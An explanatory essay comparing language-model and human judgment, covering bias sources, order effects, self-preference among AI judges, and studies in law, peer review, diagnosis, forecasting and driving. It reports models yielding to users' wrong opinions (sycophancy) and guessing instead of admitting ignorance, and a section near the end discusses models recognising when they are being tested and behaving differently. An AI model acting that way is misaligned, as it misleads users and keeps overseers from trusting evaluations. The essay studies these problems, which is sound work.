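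Other biases seem to grow with later training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. One test was for the certainty effect, people's preference for a sure prize. A model chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and separately between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The chances in the second pair are four times those in the first, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both. The bias score is the share of $3,000 choices when that prize is certain, minus the share when it isn't. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version with instruction tuning, and 0.67 for a version also trained on human feedback.

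However, the original GPT-3 may have scored zero without reasoning well, since a model that ignored the question and picked at random would get the same score. Tuning may have created the bias, or it may have revealed an existing tendency by making the model answer the question properly for the first time.

To separate these possibilities, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own tuning data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 biases. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared tuning data. On one test of logic, neither base model had much bias before tuning, and their usual tuning data moved them in opposite directions. When the data was swapped, most of the tuned models still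 moved in the direction typical of their base.

But the grouping was weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups, grouping the models by base model scored 0.10 and grouping them by tuning data scored 0.03. The two base models also have different architectures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text they were trained on from the effect of the network's design. The tuning data consisted of example answers, so swapping it didn't test the effect of human feedback.

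Developers' full later training can change a model's bias a great deal. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their chat versions on the test that asks a model for separate probabilities of success and failure. Scores fell by 6 to 16 points for all five of Alibaba's Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points for all four of Meta's Llama models. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so their starting scores are less certain. Still, the first stage of training doesn't determine which way a finished model will lean.

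Human feedback can introduce bias because raters have mistaken beliefs. If a rater wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and prefers the answer that agrees, training makes such answers more likely. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) attributes it to training that rewards helpfulness and inadvertently puts it ahead of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a Nature article by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

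The review *AI biases as asymmetries* lists model architecture as another source of bias. A language model reads its input as a sequence, so "A or B" and "B or A" are different inputs, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will make the same choice for both. By contrast, a formula that adds two test scores gives the same total in either order.

### When a learner can be less biased than its teachers

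A program that learns from biased decisions doesn't always copy the bias. The economist Bo Cowgill explains why with a mathematical model of hiring in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019). In the model, a screener chooses which applicants take a job test. The screener favours the weaker of two types of applicant, but irrelevant influences such as mood and weather sometimes tip the choice the other way. An algorithm then learns from records of each applicant's type and whether they took and passed the test. Untested applicants count as not having passed.

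Suppose 60% of career changers and 30% of graduates from a famous university would pass the test, but the screener prefers the graduates. The screener sees 1,000 pairs, each with one career changer and one graduate, and sends one person from each pair to the test.

| Career changer chosen | Passes under the screener | Recorded pass rate, career changers | Recorded pass rate, graduates | Algorithm chooses | Passes under the algorithm |
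|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of pairs | 300 | 0% | 30% | Graduates | 300 |
| 20% | 360 | 12% | 24% | Graduates | 300 |
| 40% | 420 | 24% | 18% | Career changers | 600 |
| 50% | 450 | 30% | 15% | Career changers | 600 |

In the second row, the screener tests 200 career changers, of whom 120 pass, and 800 graduates, of whom 240 pass. The algorithm sees twice as many passes among the graduates and always picks them, which loses the 60 extra passes that the screener's inconsistency had produced. In the third row, enough career changers take the test for their success to show. If q is the share of pairs in which the screener picks the career changer, the algorithm gets it right when

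q × 0.6 > (1 − q) × 0.3, or equivalently q > 1/3

A bias is easier to correct when it causes more mistakes. If only 10% of graduates would pass, q would have to exceed 14%, compared with 45% if half would pass. Kahneman wanted to remove noise from human judgment, but it is useful in training data because each lapse in the screener's bias works as a small experiment. Cowgill adds that experts may be poor teachers for an algorithm if they are more consistent than novices and just as biased.

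The threshold depends on counting untested applicants as failures. A developer who looked only at applicants who took the test would find pass rates of 60% and 30% even in the second row, and would choose correctly. This works because the screener's lapses in the model are unrelated to an applicant's ability. If a real screener picked only the most impressive career changers, the pass rate of those picked would overstate how good the rest were, which is the problem of selective labels again. With no lapses, a developer could learn nothing about career changers from either method.

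Most of the text a language model is trained on records people's opinions but not what happened when they acted on them. Raters' approval doesn't show those results either, so the model has little chance to learn from this training that a common opinion leads to bad results. Training on mathematics and programming is different, because the model makes varied attempts and a computer checks each one. An approach that few people use can earn the reward if it works, much as the career changers in the third row did.

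### Order, and the examples a model has seen

The order of two options strongly affects some models' choices, an effect that psychologists' standard tests of bias seldom measure. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. They presented every pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the records and found that, in the median run, order alone decided 40% of the items. One model chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, and another chose the second 89% of the time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Jev, the decision model tested in October 2026, also changed its answers to some questions when the options changed places.

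Asking in both orders and averaging the results stops this habit from favouring either text, but it can make a strong preference look slight. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a draft of the same article, gives the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content. In the other 20% of cases, it picks the AI's text 90% of the time. Overall, it chooses the AI's text in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of cases.

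Examples can also sway a model. Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, and give the marking model a few marked examples in its instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 answers to questions about videos, changing only its four examples. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 55% to 58% when at least two examples were marked "no", but 86% when three were marked "yes". With three marked "yes", it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected seven.

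The researchers chose the balance of "yes" and "no" examples. If they had instead drawn the examples at random from the answers to be marked, it would have been fair to infer from mostly "yes" examples that most answers were good. That inference would also have lowered the acceptance rate when most of the examples were "no", but the rate did not fall. However, the evidence comes from a single set of mostly "yes" examples, which also contained a different mix of questions from the other sets.

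### A taste for AI writing

All five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Since both texts described the same product, the models were in effect treating a style of writing as a sign of quality. The models' preference for GPT-4's writing is easier to defend for scientific papers, because the research assistants in the 2024 draft also chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than the human ones.

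On product descriptions, models chose the AI's text about as often when another model had written it (77.5% of the time) as when they had written it themselves (78.8%). Across all three kinds of text, Żatuchin estimates the extra preference for a model's own work at 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says the question bears on its business, but the data are public.

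Newer models vary much more in how they treat their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers of about equal quality, showing each pair in both orders. They measured how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%, a 31-point preference for its own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%, a 23-point preference against its own work. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. Models that wrote better answers weren't reliably fairer.

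The subtraction corrects for models that choose mainly by the order of the answers, but a model might favour its own answers simply because it prefers their style. The measure of equal quality also came from two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have preferences of their own.

Such preferences could affect who gets a job, since applicants use language models to polish their résumés and employers use them to screen applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to human ones even when the content was equally good, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025).

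### Agreeing and guessing

People also give way to social pressure, but a test for anchoring or framing wouldn't show how easily a model does. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a test that starts with multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly even when the options are reordered. The sycophancy rate is the share of those questions on which the model abandons its answer after a user states a wrong opinion. In all three models tested, the rate was higher when the user pressed the opinion over several rounds than when they stated it once.

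Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because a user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one of two answers, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions prefers the other. The chance that the user is right is then

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 61%

so the model should switch. If it had been 95% sure, the chance would be only 11%, and it should keep its answer. Starting with questions that the model answers correctly twice makes it likelier, though not certain, that switching is an error. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared models with this kind of calculation and found that they moved too far towards the user's belief.

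Models also differ in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

Artificial Analysis reports what it calls the hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience test. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). It was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026).

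The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, so a model with a higher rate can still make fewer mistakes overall. A model that knows 90 of 100 facts and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest makes six mistakes, while one that knows 50 and guesses wrongly on 20% of the rest makes ten. But a doctor who asks only about rare diseases that neither model knows would be much safer with the second. Training may encourage guessing, because if it rewards correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, a guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

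### Are machines free of noise?

Language models' verdicts contain some noise. The small OpenAI models discussed earlier changed about one verdict in seven on a repeat run. People can be about as inconsistent. The two people who marked answers for Ahmad and colleagues disagreed on 30 of 200 in one set and 28 of 200 in another, also about one in seven. The match is partly luck, since the tasks differed and the model figure compares a model with itself, while the human figure compares two people.

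Comparing two different models is closer to comparing two people. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers, each out of ten in quarter-point steps. The models gave the same score to only one answer in six and differed by more than a point on about one in 12. An organisation that replaced a varied staff with several different models would keep much of its disagreement.

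Averages over many cases are steadier than single verdicts because random changes partly cancel out. When Laurito and colleagues repeated a whole run, the share of AI texts chosen usually moved by about one percentage point. But in one case it ranged from 54% to 70%, partly because the number of unusable answers also varied.

Developers can remove most of the variation between runs by making the software always pick the most probable next word, but its answers can still change with the wording of the input. If two nurses describe the same symptoms differently, a perfectly repeatable model may still give two diagnoses, and the patient's treatment will depend on who wrote the notes. Ahmad and colleagues cite one study in which rewording or reformatting the instructions could reverse the ranking of models, and another in which the order of the examples changed accuracy by up to 30 points. In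 their own experiment, a video system's measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example was in its instructions. A fixed formula that takes its data from a form avoids both the variation between runs and the variation between wordings.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose 1,000 valuers each estimate the price of one house in a city. If their errors are independent and typically about $20,000, many cancel, and the total will typically be off by about $630,000 (20,000 × √1,000). If one model values every house $5,000 too high, the total is off by $5 million. The model values most houses more accurately than the valuers do, but it gives the city a worse estimate of its tax base.

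Errors about individuals don't cancel in this way, since a wrongly rejected applicant gains nothing when someone else is wrongly accepted. Being able to try elsewhere does help the applicant. Imagine 10,000 good applicants who each apply to five employers. If each employer's screener wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, independently of the others, only about three people are rejected everywhere (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If all five employers instead use one model that makes a quarter as many mistakes, wrongly rejecting 5%, but gives the same answer each time, 500 are rejected everywhere because the mistakes all fall on the same people.

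Human screeners aren't fully independent, because they share prejudices. Suppose they wrongly reject 35% of good applicants from one half of the population and 5% from the other. About 26 of the 10,000 would then be rejected everywhere, which is more than the three expected if screeners were independent but far fewer than the model's 500. A little noise in the model would help some of those 500, since another run might accept them.

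Buying from different developers would help only if their models made different mistakes. The models that favoured GPT-4's product descriptions came from four companies. Żatuchin also cites a study by Wu and colleagues of what makes AI search engines favour a web page. It found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules. A shared error is at least easier to find than thousands of separate human ones, and correcting it in one model corrects it for everyone who uses that model.

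## Models and experts compared on the same decisions

Lists of human biases can't show whether an AI system would make fewer or less serious errors than people on the same decisions. The best evidence comes from giving a model and experts the same cases and information, then marking both against a standard fixed beforehand. Researchers have now come close to this in law, peer review, medicine and forecasting, though few of their studies meet every condition.

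It matters who decides which answers are correct, since the standard can favour either the model or the experts. The choice of cases matters too, because a method that does well on common cases may fail on rare ones. If the experts do worse, the remedy depends on the cause. Averaging several opinions reduces noise, a good database makes up for missing knowledge, and more staff would help people who lack time. Only errors caused by bias support the argument that human biases show AI judgment would be better, although a model that is more accurate for some other reason is still more accurate.

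### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already completed. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed it around a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Participants decided a simulated appeal by a man accused of war crimes. Some read a sympathetic portrait of him and others an unsympathetic one. Separately, the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent (earlier court rulings) or conflicted with it.

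Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried to make the model act more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Even when they told it to consider sympathy, it treated the defendant's character as legally irrelevant. The evidence on judges is limited because only 31 took part, about eight for each of the four versions of the case.

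For *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a case that 61 federal judges had decided. A driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in an accident, and the court must decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule settles the matter by a stated fact, such as the place of the accident, while a standard requires the court to weigh several considerations, such as how closely each state is connected to the people involved.

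GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, and someone guessing between two states' laws would be right about half the time. With only 61 judges, their true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 65%, but even the top of that range is far below GPT-5's score. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference could be due to chance.

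In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described the judges' decisions as inconsistent, with occasional mistakes of fact or law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Inconsistency between judges is noise, and the mistakes seem to come from a lack of knowledge or time. In a real case, lawyers for each side would point out the other's mistakes and a clerk might check the judge's draft, so the experiment probably makes courts look worse than they are. It also used only one kind of case, so it can't show how GPT-5 or the judges would handle a case that the people who wrote the law had not foreseen.

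### Are judges who feel sympathy making a mistake?

A judge who lets sympathy affect an appeal has made an error by the standard of the experiments, but Posner and Saran doubt that standard. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote from their paper and they lightly edited, argues that experienced judges depart from strict rules because they can tell when a precedent would produce an unjust result. Posner asked his lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Experienced judges are presumably better at their job than students, so a model that decides like a student has a weakness.

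This argument assumes that experience improves judgment, but the evidence is mixed. Experience made little difference to clinicians' accuracy in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, while more experienced asylum judges were less prone to the gambler's fallacy. Experienced judges who depart from a rule may have learned when an exception is justified, or only that nobody will stop them.

Discretion is also easier to defend when the facts that influence a judge are relevant to the question. A defendant's good character could be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it seems less relevant to whether a lower court applied the law correctly. And if sympathy is a proper ground for a decision, judges should be willing to state it in their written reasons. Posner says that judges' public justifications often differ from how they really decide, and that models learn only from the public justifications.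 If he is right, this may explain a model's formalism.

Still, a rule that seems fair in general can be cruel in a particular case, and someone has to notice when it is. Meehl's test for exceptions was to count how often they turned out to be right. Nobody can apply that test to the war crimes appeal, because no later event will show which decision was just. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did, but not who decided better. The judges look worse in the car accident case, because getting the facts wrong isn't a use of discretion.

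Many legal questions have no predetermined correct answer. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for 25 quantities that a court might have to judge reasonable, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how many days the government can detain an immigrant it wants to remove. They also surveyed 500 laypeople, asking about half for a reasonable quantity and the rest for an ideal one. Each model answered every question 20 times and had to give a number without reasoning first.

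The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers but varied less, and some models applied a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule. The models' answers also favoured the government and companies more than the human answers did, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. These questions about what is reasonable have no true answer, so nobody can say whether the models or the people made larger errors. Replacing jurors with a model would reduce disagreement, but some of that disagreement reflects real differences in what people consider reasonable.

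### Reviewing scientific papers

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's draft, point out its faults and advise a journal on whether to publish it. Most reviewers are unpaid and busy, so an AI system could beat them without being very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) therefore uses unusually good human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to write constructive reviews of drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

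The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the paper and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with instructions written for an AI and access to web search, which it used about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each human review with an AI one in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

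The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. GPT-5.5 also judged seven areas separately, such as methods and use of sources, and ranked the AI review higher in at least 87% of pairs in each. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from an AI, each compared the same ten pairs and preferred the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. That is a small sample, and EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that the editors had not read the papers. Without reading a paper, an editor can recognise a thorough and helpful review but can't easily tell whether its criticisms are true.

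King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers, using the AI reviews written without web access. They found the AI's claims incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) and the human reviewers' claims incorrect in 152 of 956 (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong only if something in the paper contradicted it, which is a firmer standard than an editor's preference. These errors look more like hasty reading than bias, although the service paid its reviewers to read the whole paper.

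Models tend to prefer AI writing, even when another model wrote it, so a near-perfect score from an AI judge is suspicious, and using a judge from a different company is only a weak safeguard. A better check was to rewrite the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage after this change, and also when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, adds that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it could also read the full paper. The judge could still share the AI reviewer's idea of what deserves criticism, and rewriting the style would not remove that. The editors' judgments are the best evidence that this shared idea does not explain the AI reviews' advantage.

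Erz (2026) raises other problems in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. He reports that almost all the papers were quantitative, that a language model had drawn up the areas for judging the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. He uses models to check his own drafts and believes they review papers very well, so he disputes the design more than the result.

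King and Worthington did not test whether authors' revisions improved the papers, what would happen to science if a few models wrote most reviews, or whether an AI should advise editors on what to publish. Earlier comparisons had conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers of 119 papers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 papers higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

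### When specialists mark each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used a more demanding standard. They split the reviews of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*, into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

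| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The best human reviewers were right more often than any of the models, but more of their correct criticisms were minor. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant.

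These models made more errors than the best human reviewers, whereas King and Worthington's made fewer than well-paid reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues also compared the models with the best of up to three people, chosen after the scientists had read the reviews, and the best of three will tend to look better than the average reviewer. Their scientists could also mark a criticism wrong for ignoring the customs of a small field, even if nothing in the paper contradicted it. The models' three main sources of error were poor knowledge of such customs, losing track of material spread across long files, and making too much of small faults.

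Two features of the design may have helped the models. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average, and a reviewer limited to five will leave out minor points such as typing errors. The models' criticisms also came with labelled quotations, so the scientists rating them could probably tell which criticisms came from models. The scientists' ratings were also an imperfect standard, because two scientists rating the same criticism chose the same one of three levels of significance only 60% of the time.

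Kim and colleagues also found that the models repeated one another. Two criticisms of the same paper from different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for different human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together commented on the targets of 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. A journal that replaced one of three human reviewers with a model would lose little variety and gain some valid points that no person had raised. Replacing all three would lose many of the criticisms that people make.

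### Diagnosis

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. The system diagnosed about 83% of the cases correctly. Doctors who could look things up got about 36% right, according to the Chinese-language article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网. The doctors were generalists, and the system chose tests with a lower estimated cost than theirs, according to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), from International Business Times UK.

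MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises it as evidence comes in. Another chooses up to three tests in each round, preferring those that would help distinguish between the remaining diagnoses. A third looks for evidence against whatever diagnosis the others favour, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the work.

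In one case, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued a nerve disorder through several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gums and teeth to the patient's stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. The researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and an earlier model, o3, sometimes kept to their first diagnosis for too long.

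That mistake resembles anchoring, and Microsoft countered it with a procedure that assigns someone to argue the other side. A hospital could use the same procedure with a human team. The test compared a single model organised as a panel with doctors who had no such panel, so part of the gap may come from how the panel was organised.

Answers can be checked reliably because each published case ends with an established diagnosis. But nearly all the cases are rare or puzzling, which is why the journal published them. A doctor who expects common illnesses will do badly on them but well in an ordinary clinic. Suppose 10,000 patients have certain symptoms and ten of them have a rare disease. A system that detects 83% of cases would find about eight of the ten, and a doctor who detects 36% would find about four. If the system also wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the other patients and the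 doctor in 0.5%, the system would send about 500 people without the disease for tests and the doctor about 50. Those two false-alarm rates are invented, and the real ones can't be measured from a set of cases in which every patient has something unusual.

The doctors probably fell short mainly because they lacked specialist knowledge. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist, so outperforming generalists on these cases is weaker evidence of better judgment than the gap suggests. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* used a stronger comparison group.

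In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read discussions of the same cases by an AI system called CaBot and by experts in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 attempts, fewer than expected from guessing. On a subset of 22 cases, they also rated CaBot's discussions higher for the quality of the diagnoses, the reasons given, the citations and how engaging they were. These are ratings of written discussions, and a well-written discussion can still reach the wrong diagnosis.

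The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options. The right treatment depends partly on what the patient wants, so choosing one is closer to a preference task than diagnosis is, and a journal cannot publish a single correct answer with the case.

### Forecasting

Forecasting has the clearest standard of these comparisons, because events settle who was right and nobody can know the answer beforehand. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead when the institute tested GPT-4.5. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* described a system whose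 accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

By July 2026 several AI systems had likely matched the accuracy of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The gap could therefore be due to chance, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

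The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. It also complains that many of the questions can be answered from sports or climate records and have little to do with the problems its clients bring.

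The most serious objection is that models may copy the market. ForecastBench gives models the current market price of a question, which is itself a forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't reliably beat it either. A copied price can be a very good forecast, but models can't copy one when no market exists, such as when a company wants to know whether its own product will sell.

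Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests in which AI systems (bots) and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. A score of zero means the best ten bots, as a team, did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse.

| Contest | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
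| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests but in neither of the last two. Compared individually, people still did better in the summer of 2026, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so someone who picked a bot without knowing its record could do much worse than the headline figure.

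One correct forecast can't show whether people or AI systems judge better. As an example of human superiority, Good Judgment cites September 2025, when its superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, while an AI system tested by the Financial Times dropped below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. But if the true chance was 95%, forecasts of 100% and 90% were equally far from it, and over many such questions they would have the same average squared error. Good Judgment also says that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be stronger evidence.

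Bias explains little of why people fall short of models at forecasting. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks that models have worse judgment than people and make up for it with research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. The company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He argues that models work fast enough to look up base rates where a person would have to rely on judgment.

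### Driving

Most of these studies measure answers to questions. Driving data show what happened when a machine made the decisions, although Waymo's driverless cars don't run on a chatbot. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). No expert had to decide the right answer, because a crash that injures someone is bad by any standard.

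Waymo did the analysis itself, and the comparison with human drivers has to be limited to comparable driving because people also drive in places and weather that Waymo avoids. Waymo can adjust for the roads its cars use, but its figures can't show how the cars would do on roads they have never driven.

Even 270 million miles is too few to compare rates of fatal crashes. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had about three over that distance, and self-driving cars that were no safer could have had none by luck. Unusual situations can also cause many self-driving cars to make mistakes at once. In November 2026 several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A drunk driver might have made the same mistake, but the drivers behind would probably not have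 followed. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but California barred its cars from freeways.

Many crashes by human drivers come from tiredness, drink or a glance at a phone. The same driver can therefore be safe on one trip and dangerous on the next, which is closer to noise than to cognitive bias. Kahneman's argument for rules that fatigue doesn't affect fits driving better than the argument from anchoring or framing does.

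### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only while it is being tested, which also weakens these comparisons. OpenAI reported in a system card (a published account of a model's tests and risks) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026).

How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the test measures. Recognition could affect how much effort the model puts in, whether it admits uncertainty, and whether it keeps to the rules, but it doesn't tell the model which disease a patient has or whether the Federal Reserve will cut rates next month. GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident case is therefore good evidence that it can apply the law, but weaker evidence that it would do so for every litigant in ordinary use.

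People also know when they are in an experiment. The judges who decided the war crimes appeal knew that their decision would send nobody to prison, so they may have taken less care than they would in court. If models try harder in tests and people try less hard, the comparison exaggerates the models' advantage. Waymo's record largely avoids this problem because it comes from real trips. A court or hospital could get nearly as good evidence by mixing old cases with known outcomes into a model's daily work, if the model couldn't tell them from new ones.

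## What happens when people and models decide together

Most proposals for AI in courts and hospitals keep a person in charge of the decision, so the relevant measure is how well the person and the AI perform together. Kahneman wanted the algorithm to make the final decision. In *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Relihan reports that Kahneman told a 2018 conference that people who can override an algorithm do so too often, based on biased and noisy impressions. He made an exception for rare emergencies, such as when a bank's program approves a loan and an employee notices that the borrower has been arrested for fraud.

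Others hope that people and models will correct each other, because they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than either alone. But the study combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately, so it didn't test what usually happens in practice, where one person sees the model's answer and decides how to use it.

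### Do pairs beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

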